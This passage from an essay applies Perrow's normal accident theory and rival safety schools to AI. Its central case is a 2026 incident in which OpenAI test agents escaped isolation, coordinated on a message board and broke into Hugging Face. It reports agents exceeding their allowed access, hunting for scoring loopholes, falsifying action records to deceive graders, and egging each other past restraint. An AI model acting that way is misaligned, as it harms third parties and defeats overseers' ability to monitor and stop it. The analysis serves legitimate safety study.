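In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while taking a test called ExploitGym. In the test, an agent has to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but they all had access to the same internal store of software packages.

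OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report give the main events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in the software store |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store, and at around this time an internal team notices unauthorised access and messages |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the agents' message board, but they advise that the test can continue |
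| 4–7 July | The store fails under the agents' activity; staff repair it and testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to their part in the break-in |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

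METR studied the agents' written reasoning and concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored. They had already found a way to work out the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scoring program to check their method. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI attributed the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which sounds much like Perrow's definition. The three elements were impossible tasks, the agents' persistence over long periods and the influence of their messages on each other. The 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Several of the surrounding faults were also minor by themselves. An impossible task normally wastes only computing time,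 and a shared software store is a convenience. But OpenAI tested highly capable hacking agents without the monitors it used elsewhere, which was a serious omission.

Whether anyone anticipated the interaction depends on whose knowledge counts, as it did with the engineer's memo after Davis-Besse. An internal team had seen the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. The staff who responded to an alert on 27 June had linked the activity to the message board and to attempts to move through the network, but still advised against stopping the test. OpenAI did not connect its agents with Hugging Face until 23 days after that alert and nine days after the break-in began.

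The evidence of tight coupling is mixed. Events moved quickly, with more than 50 agents joining the new message board within a few hours of its first message. But Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI stopped the tests soon after it investigated the alert on 19 July. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A day is plenty of time to stop a test, but OpenAI lacked a warning that people recognised as serious.

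Perrow's scheme also has no good place for the agents themselves, because they searched for combinations of faults, while his theory assumes that faults combine by accident. Suppose a system has 1,000 weaknesses and one of the 499,500 possible pairs opens a way out. If each weakness comes into play by chance on one day in a thousand, independently of the others, the two in that pair will coincide about once in a million days, or 2,700 years. If 700 agents each try ten new pairs an hour and share their results, they will try every pair in about 71 hours. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a system can be safe from random faults and unsafe with agents inside it.

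The agents' messages could also weaken an individual agent's restraint. One agent noted that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and went ahead. Xie and colleagues' experiments suggested that errors spread more easily when they appear to carry authority, and here the first agent acted as if the instruction carried authority, though the agent that posted it had none.

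This was an attack from Hugging Face's perspective but an accident from OpenAI's, since nobody at OpenAI had ordered it. It has features of a system accident, but it is best described as an accident caused by components that pursue goals. Perrow did not need this category for components such as valves and pumps, which have no goals.

### Misaligned agents or missing safeguards?

People who work on *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, have mostly blamed the agents' behaviour, and there is good evidence for this. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the system's limits became more common during training, and that training then reinforced them. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. Of the 533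 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly took part. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

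Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, put more weight on the system around the agents. They regard the incident as primarily a security failure and argue that known methods would have prevented it. They would spend additional money on controlling agents before aligning them, and they want standards for how AI companies govern themselves. They don't think the problem is solved, because agents will keep improving and the controls must keep up. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

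Security specialists at IANS were blunter in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), which emphasises missed warning signs and gaps in monitoring and governance. STAMP, a method of safety analysis that treats an organisation and its technology as a structure of controls, leads to a similar view. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies it to AI. An analyst using this approach would probably spend less time on what was wrong with the agents than on who could stop the test on 27 June, what those people knew and why they let it continue.

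OpenAI's own experiments support the emphasis on safeguards. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, their tendency to attack the infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some comparisons. But agents can also target the safeguards. METR found that agents had altered records of their actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. These alterations were small tests meant to deceive the scoring program, not people, but an agent that can falsify such records could also mislead a monitor that relies on them. OpenAI's proposed remedy depends heavily on monitors that read written reasoning, and Google's training run showed how one misplaced penalty can make that reasoning less informative.

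Hochstein concluded instead that agents can pursue a goal in ways no human colleague would consider reasonable, and he expects their behaviour to become harder to predict as they improve. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue that the agents had reached the limits of their generality, because a language model can carry a plan forward but cannot step back and question it. That fits the agents that kept attacking for a check that did not exist, but it fits less well with those that read the message board, described the attack as clearly unethical and refused to take part. Archer and Suhendra could reply that these agents were only following another learned pattern, but then it is hard to see what behaviour would count against their view.

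Either better-behaved agents or better safeguards would probably have prevented this incident, so neither side has identified the only cause. Neither explanation makes it a clear case of a normal accident. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that known precautions would have been enough, it belongs with the accidents Perrow excluded because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. If the main cause was a tendency the agents acquired in training, then hundreds of them misbehaved for the same reason, which is closer to one failure repeated many times than to many small failures combining by chance.

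### The limits of four cases

Well-known incidents are a biased sample. The ChatGPT update and Anthropic's bugs became public because users complained, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A fault that nobody outside a company notices may never be reported publicly. The sample also favours incidents that lasted long enough to be interesting over those that an engineer stopped quickly.

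Without a count of contained failures, it is impossible to tell how prone these systems are to system accidents. One system accident in a year would suggest robust systems if two faults had overlapped 1,000 times at these companies, and fragile ones if they had overlapped only three times, yet the published record could look the same in both cases. For this purpose, event reports for AI services, like those nuclear utilities sent to their regulator, would be more useful than a few more detailed case studies.

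The accounts also come largely from the companies involved, which have an interest in describing their failures as subtle. Anthropic and OpenAI still published embarrassing details, and METR investigated one of the four cases from outside the company. But METR's team had only six days at OpenAI's offices, could not query the main model involved, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though it describes these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the alerts were outside the agreed scope, so OpenAI is the only source for the claim that monitors would have given a day's warning. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

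Hindsight affects the answers too. OpenAI improved its monitors using what it had learned from the break-in, then found that the improved monitors would have detected it, which is a much easier test than detecting something new. Its two accounts also differ on how clear the early signs were. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the accompanying article it wrote "should have". If the signs only could have triggered a response, the accident may have been as hard to foresee as Perrow's theory requires, but if they should have, it was avoidable and can be explained without his theory.

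## Whether such accidents are inevitable

The fourth premise of the five-step argument is Perrow's theory that systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling have system accidents. Perrow wrote that the two properties "inevitably will produce an accident". *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, an analysis of an aviation example, quotes this phrase and objects that the properties alone can't cause an accident. A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled even when it runs safely, so something else has to go wrong. Perrow's fuller argument, in *Accidents, Normal*, is that nothing people design, build and run is perfect. Every part fails sometimes, and eventually several failures will coincide in a way that defeats the safeguards.

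### Two arguments from probability

Suppose a system has 100 latent faults, which are faults that exist already but have done no harm yet. The numbers of possible pairs and triples are

$$\binom{100}{2} = 4{,}950 \qquad \binom{100}{3} = 161{,}700$$

A system can have too many combinations of faults to test without any of them being disastrous. An assembly line with 100 latent faults has 4,950 pairs of faults, as does a neural network with 100. If one pair in a thousand interacts dangerously, about five pairs are dangerous, but there may be none. Concluding from the number of combinations alone that some must be disastrous therefore assumes interactive complexity instead of demonstrating it.

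It also assumes that the faults will be active together. If each fault is active for a fraction $q$ of the time, independently of the others, the average number of combinations of $k$ faults active at any moment is $\binom{100}{k}q^k$:

| Each fault is active | Single faults | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 10% of the time | 10 | 49.5 | 161.7 |

Combinations of faults outnumber single faults only in the badly maintained system. In this example, better maintenance cuts single faults by a factor of ten and combinations of three faults by a factor of a thousand. Combinations fall by less if the faults share a cause, because the faults then tend to appear together.

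A second argument concerns exposure. If an event has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening each time a system runs, the chance that it happens at least once in a billion runs is

$$1 - \left(1 - 10^{-9}\right)^{10^9} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 63\%$$

After ten billion runs, the chance is above 99.99 per cent. A popular AI service can reach a billion runs within days, so rare events matter a great deal to companies that operate such services.

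This calculation assumes that the risk never changes. Suppose instead that engineers halve it after every billion runs. However long the system runs, the expected number of events then never exceeds $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \dots = 2$, and the chance of at least one never exceeds $1 - e^{-2}$, or about 86 per cent, so the event is still likely but not inevitable. The calculation also treats the runs as independent, although all runs of one model use the same weights. More runs will not create a dangerous flaw in those weights, but an existing flaw may cause harm many times.

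Even if both assumptions are granted, the exposure argument applies to anything with a fixed chance of happening, such as a typing error or a stuck valve, and shows that some failure will occur. A system accident requires at least two failures that interact in a way nobody anticipated, and a disaster requires further conditions. Perrow lists some of them for a chemical leak: a large volume of toxic material, the wrong wind, and people living nearby who have no warning. The US government counted 17 releases over 20 years that had the catastrophic potential of Bhopal, none of which met the other conditions.

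That record offers limited reassurance. Even if each release had a one-in-twenty chance of becoming a catastrophe, the probability of avoiding one all 17 times would be $0.95^{17}$, or about 42 per cent.

### Tests on oil refineries

Few researchers have tested Perrow's theory statistically. Frederick Wolf did so in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). His work is especially relevant to the argument about neural networks because refineries run transformation processes, heating crude oil and turning it into different substances.

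According to Sammarco, Wolf measured interactive complexity by treating a refinery as a set of process units, the pipes linking them, and the points where they connect and where staff monitor flow, pressure and temperature. From these he calculated an index of the greatest number of states the refinery could be in. This number grows quickly as parts are added. Ten valves that can each be open or closed have 1,024 possible combined states, and twenty have more than a million. Wolf used this index to reach the finding, mentioned earlier, that complex, tightly coupled refineries had more releases, fires and explosions.

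Wolf's method avoids a weakness in Perrow's chart. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred how complex a system was from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues quote this footnote in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) and recommend classifying systems by their actual design, as Wolf's index does for refineries. Wolf also compared plants with broadly similar hazards, whereas Perrow's chart includes systems as different as nuclear plants and post offices.

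*Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) examined 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship between a refinery's available resources and its accidental releases ($p = 0.01$). If the two were unrelated, chance would produce a relationship at least this strong in about one sample in a hundred. The p-value does not measure the size of the effect. Wolf suggested that tight coupling may result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. For example, a company that cuts spare staff removes slack that the chemical process would have allowed.

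*Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, which also covered 70 US refineries over those years, controlled for complexity and coupling and found that resources were related to injury rates too. Capital spending on health, safety and the environment was not significantly related to injuries or releases.

The main difficulty is that these studies count releases regardless of cause. The Center for Public Integrity (2011) found that companies blamed equipment failure for about half of the roughly 7,600 accidental releases that refineries reported over a decade. Many of those were probably component failures. Refinery size could also explain part of the result. If every valve has the same small chance of leaking, a refinery with twice as many valves will have twice as many leaks, even if no two faults ever interact. The larger refinery will also tend to score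 higher on an index that counts units and pipes.

To test Perrow's mechanism, a researcher would have to compare refineries of similar size and separate the releases with one cause from those in which several failures interacted. Wolf's results are good evidence that complex, tightly coupled plants have more accidents, but they don't establish that these were system accidents. No comparison of accident rates could show that they were inevitable. A similar study of AI agents would need many companies using them for the same job, a complexity score based on each system's design, and a complete count of incidents.

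### How many accidents the theory covers

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins is one of the theory's most persistent critics. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins (1999) argued that the theory applies to a very small category of accidents, that its ill-defined terms make that category unclear, and that it is wrong in some crucial respects. He also thought it had little relevance to policy. Wolf's index partly addresses the complaint about definitions, but only for refineries.

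Perrow conceded that few accidents are normal accidents. He excluded *Challenger*, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez*, so the best-known disasters of the years just after his book appeared do not support the fourth premise.

Bianchi and colleagues are not alone in applying Perrow's ideas to Chernobyl anyway. *Unsafe at any AUC* says that no single component failed at Chernobyl and that the harm came from interactions between parts that worked as their designers had imagined. But it also says that the Soviet leadership rushed the construction of reactors, and that the fatal safety test was delayed into the night so that factories could meet their quotas. In Perrow's typical system accident, there is no such pressure and "no one did anything seriously wrong". Anyone who uses Chernobyl as a warning about AI is therefore relying on a broader theory than Perrow's.

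Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, goes further and argues that even Perrow's leading case does not fit Perrow's theory. He attributes the accident to management failures, particularly in communicating information, and adds that this explanation takes the blame off front-line operators just as well as Perrow's does. The memo that circulated inside Babcock and Wilcox without reaching other plants is strong evidence for his view.

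Perrow acknowledges that people at all levels of the company running Three Mile Island did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He claims that an accident would eventually have happened even if they had. Because they apparently hadn't, the accident there can't be used to test his claim.

Perrow has a good reply to explanations that blame management. After an accident, investigators find conditions A and B and blame them, but nobody investigates the plants that had A and B and no accident. If 60 out of 100 plants have bad communication and one of the 60 has an accident, bad communication explains little about why the accident happened at that plant. The same objection applies to explaining a single accident by complexity and coupling, so Wolf's comparison of many refineries is better evidence than Perrow's case studies.

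### Organisations that rarely fail

Research on *high-reliability organisations*, which do dangerous work with very few accidents, poses a different challenge. Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that this research began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley, where she worked with Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin. The researchers studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids, and attributed their good safety records to expertise, a high priority on safety, and close attention to small problems. Perrow's theory would be in doubt if these organisations ran complex, tightly coupled systems almost without accidents.

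Leveson and colleagues doubt that air traffic control and aircraft carriers are tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere. These systems have slack, so their safety is compatible with Perrow's theory.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also criticise Roberts's test for high reliability, which an organisation passes if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. A chemical plant that could explode in any second has 86,400 chances to do so each day, so it could have a fatal explosion every day and still pass.

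A more important difficulty for neural networks is that their builders lack the "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations" that La Porte and his co-author Paula Consolini attributed to high-reliability organisations. This lack of knowledge is the first premise of the five-step argument. The organisations also used stable technology. Carriers went through only a few major changes in nearly 75 years, while AI companies may replace a model within months. The best safety records therefore come from organisations working in conditions that AI companies mostly lack, though some of their practices could still be useful.

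One such practice lets even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck abort a landing. This works because aborting puts the plane in a safe state and the sailor doesn't need to know what is happening elsewhere. An AI company could likewise let every employee stop a test. Stopping the test at OpenAI on 27 June 2026 would probably have had little downside.

Letting anyone stop a system is more dangerous when stopping can itself cause harm. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to planes taking off on a crossing runway. If someone stops an AI agent halfway through moving a database, it may leave some records in the old place and some in the new. Engineers have to build in a safe stopping point before they let everyone stop the system.

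### When safeguards cause accidents

The political scientist Scott Sagan defended Perrow against the high-reliability researchers. He compared both theories with accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system and found that Perrow's fitted better. He also expected accidents because people have limited attention and information, and because groups within an organisation put their own interests ahead of safety. He concluded, in a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, that the problems reflected "the inherent limits of organizational safety" and not incompetence.

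He also admitted that the military had done better than anyone should have expected. No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Leveson and colleagues point out that readers can take Sagan's near misses as evidence either of luck or that the defences worked.

Sagan's argument about redundancy is easier to test. A backup can cause the accident it was meant to prevent, as happened at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

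In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan applied the idea to guards at nuclear sites. He argued that more guards may make a site less secure for three reasons: one of them may be working for the attackers (a common-mode error), each may leave the work to the others (social shirking), and managers who feel safer may take more risks (overcompensation).

How much this matters depends on the numbers. Suppose a lone guard stops an attack 75 per cent of the time. If each of $n$ guards has an independent chance $e_n$ of stopping it, together they succeed with probability

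$$1 - (1 - e_n)^n$$

In Sagan's illustration of shirking, every added guard lowers each guard's chance of success by 15 percentage points. Two guards succeed 84 per cent of the time, five succeed 56 per cent of the time, and six are useless. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) instead multiplies each guard's chance by 0.85 for every guard added. Five guards then succeed about 92 per cent of the time, and the success rate never reaches zero.

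Bunn concluded that Sagan had warned that extra guards might do harm but had not proved it, and recommended measuring the effect in exercises with mock attackers. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) later simulated a security system in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. But a simulation's results also depend on how strong its author assumes each effect to be.

The same concerns apply when a company adds models to check other models. Kohli's nine model judges were worth only about two independent votes because they made the same mistakes. Users who trust an automatic checker may also give an agent riskier jobs. But companies can test checkers far more easily than nuclear sites can test guards. Anthropic's classifier caught many more dangerous commands than human testers did, although the trial did not measure whether people took more risks once they had it.

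### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Leveson and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that Perrow and the high-reliability researchers both confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it keeps meeting its specification, while a system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable losses. A system can cause such losses even when every part is reliable, and it can be safe even when some parts are unreliable.

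One example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced brief false signals, which was normal. The software interpreted the signals as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still above the surface. The legs, software and engines all worked as specified, so more reliable software would not have prevented the accident.

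Perrow could reply that he counts a bad design as a failure. But then the lander had one failure, so his definition would make this a component failure accident, even though the harm came from an interaction nobody had planned. His definition has the same problem with wrong answers from an intact neural network. Leveson's approach avoids this problem because engineers don't have to count failures. They list the states that the system must never enter, then look for ways to prevent them.

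Engineers can make systems safer without adding redundancy, which weakens the claim that accidents are inevitable. Dulac and colleagues agree with Perrow that redundancy adds complexity, but they consider it one of the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, separate parts that don't need to be connected, or fit an interlock that blocks a dangerous action. Some of these changes make the system simpler. Other measures limit the damage whatever the cause, such as lifeboats on a ship or rollback and isolation for an AI agent.

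A constraint works only against a hazard that someone has thought of. A rule that no command may delete the backups would have protected PocketOS from any agent, however strange its reasoning. It is much harder to list every state that a general-purpose agent with internet access should never reach.

Leveson and colleagues are less convincing when they use accident rates against Perrow's chart. They point out that commercial aviation is very safe, though he considered it complex and tightly coupled, and that mining and "manufacturing plants" such as refineries have many accidents. But Perrow classed chemical plants as complex and tightly coupled, and he never claimed that such systems have the most accidents overall. He expected mining to have many component failure accidents.

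The comparison does have to take hazards into account. A transformation process is dangerous only if it produces high energy or toxins that can escape control, and baking, for example, does not. So even if neural networks were perfectly analogous to chemical reactions, we still wouldn't know how dangerous a network is.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow that complex systems are more likely to have accidents, because engineers can't anticipate all the interactions. But they deny that any industry is bound to have them, since engineers choose how complex and how tightly coupled a design is. Perrow also accepted that designs can become less complex, as when the jet engine replaced the piston engine. On this reading, the fourth premise is that people should expect accidents as long as they keep the same design. Simpler designs are often less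 efficient, so how much risk to accept is partly a political question.

Perrow also took some reassurance from the year 2000, when many computers could not handle the new date. Engineers had repaired most of them in advance, and the remaining failures stayed isolated. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. *Unsafe at any AUC* mentions the faulty update to a security program that disabled computers around the world in 2024. That failure shows that one widely copied fault can do great damage even without interacting with other faults.

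### What each school recommends for AI

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) applies research on high-reliability organisations to AI. He argues that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI together must work as one of these organisations. They study every failure and near miss, look for several explanations of anything odd, and keep a few people constantly aware of the system's state. Their staff practise improvising, and anyone can halt operations. Dietterich wants AI systems to support this by watching for anomalies and passing problems to the right person.

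Some of his proposals could add to the problem. He recommends groups of diverse models, which help less when the models make the same errors. He would also let an AI monitor its human colleagues for overconfidence or complacency and stop operations when it detects either, but this adds another controller whose mistakes can interact with everyone else's.

Dietterich's advice on where not to use AI is stronger. He concludes that nobody should deploy it where the organisation around it can't be highly reliable. Over 15 deployments at public events, police in South Wales used face recognition to catch 234 people with outstanding warrants, but they also had 2,451 false alarms, so 91.3 per cent of alarms were false. Officers at an event can check each match before they act, but an officer with a body camera who is confronting a possibly armed suspect can't. In Perrow's terms, an error rate that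 is tolerable in a loosely coupled system is dangerous in a tightly coupled one.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) builds on Leveson's work. One of its examples is software that predicts where crimes will occur. Even if the model satisfies a mathematical definition of fairness, police who patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily will make more arrests there, and those arrests become the data for the next model. Developers cannot break this loop by improving the model alone.

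Dobbe also says that anyone controlling a process needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe, and a model of the process. For a person supervising an AI system, that model has to include how the AI behaves. Opacity makes such a model harder to form, which explains why opacity matters more clearly than the claim that opaque systems are interactively complex.

Some constraints work even when nobody can explain the network. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The car's vision system could not identify the lorry, and US investigators found that Autopilot's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe suggests either ensuring that the car can detect such predictable hazards or allowing the system to operate only where its errors can't lead to danger. The second remedy requires knowledge of roads and the system's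 limits, but not of the network's weights.

*Unsafe at any AUC* mainly emphasises organisational causes. It argues that people usually knew about the hazards behind famous disasters but failed to act because of money, haste or politics. It criticises AI companies for treating test scores as evidence of safety, since a score describes only one component of a system. It recommends appointing critics to look for ways a system could fail, but warns that they achieve little without independence, protection and influence over decisions. An organisation should agree beforehand which concerns will stop a launch. OpenAI's expert testers had a chance to say that the new GPT-4o felt wrong, but the company had no agreement that such doubts would stop the launch.

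The paper also rejects the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, but this argument is weaker. The 2026 forum essay *Engineering a Safer World*, named after a book by Leveson, accepts that safety belongs to the whole system but argues that AI differs from other technology because a capable agent can act on the people and organisations meant to constrain it, for instance by falsifying the logs they read. METR found agents altering records during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Safety engineering for such agents therefore has to include security against them.

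Perrow's recommendations depend on how much harm a system could do. If one accident could kill hundreds of people or contaminate large areas, he thought society should abandon the system, scale it back sharply, or redesign it to be more linear and loosely coupled. A network that drafts letters for a clerk needs none of these measures. Abandoning an agent that controls a chemical plant would mean returning to conventional controls, and scaling it back could mean letting it advise the operators without moving any valves.

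Engineers can usually add a delay or a separate backup to the deployed system easily. Making the network itself simpler is harder because it still takes a great deal of compute, as Gao and colleagues found with their sparse networks.
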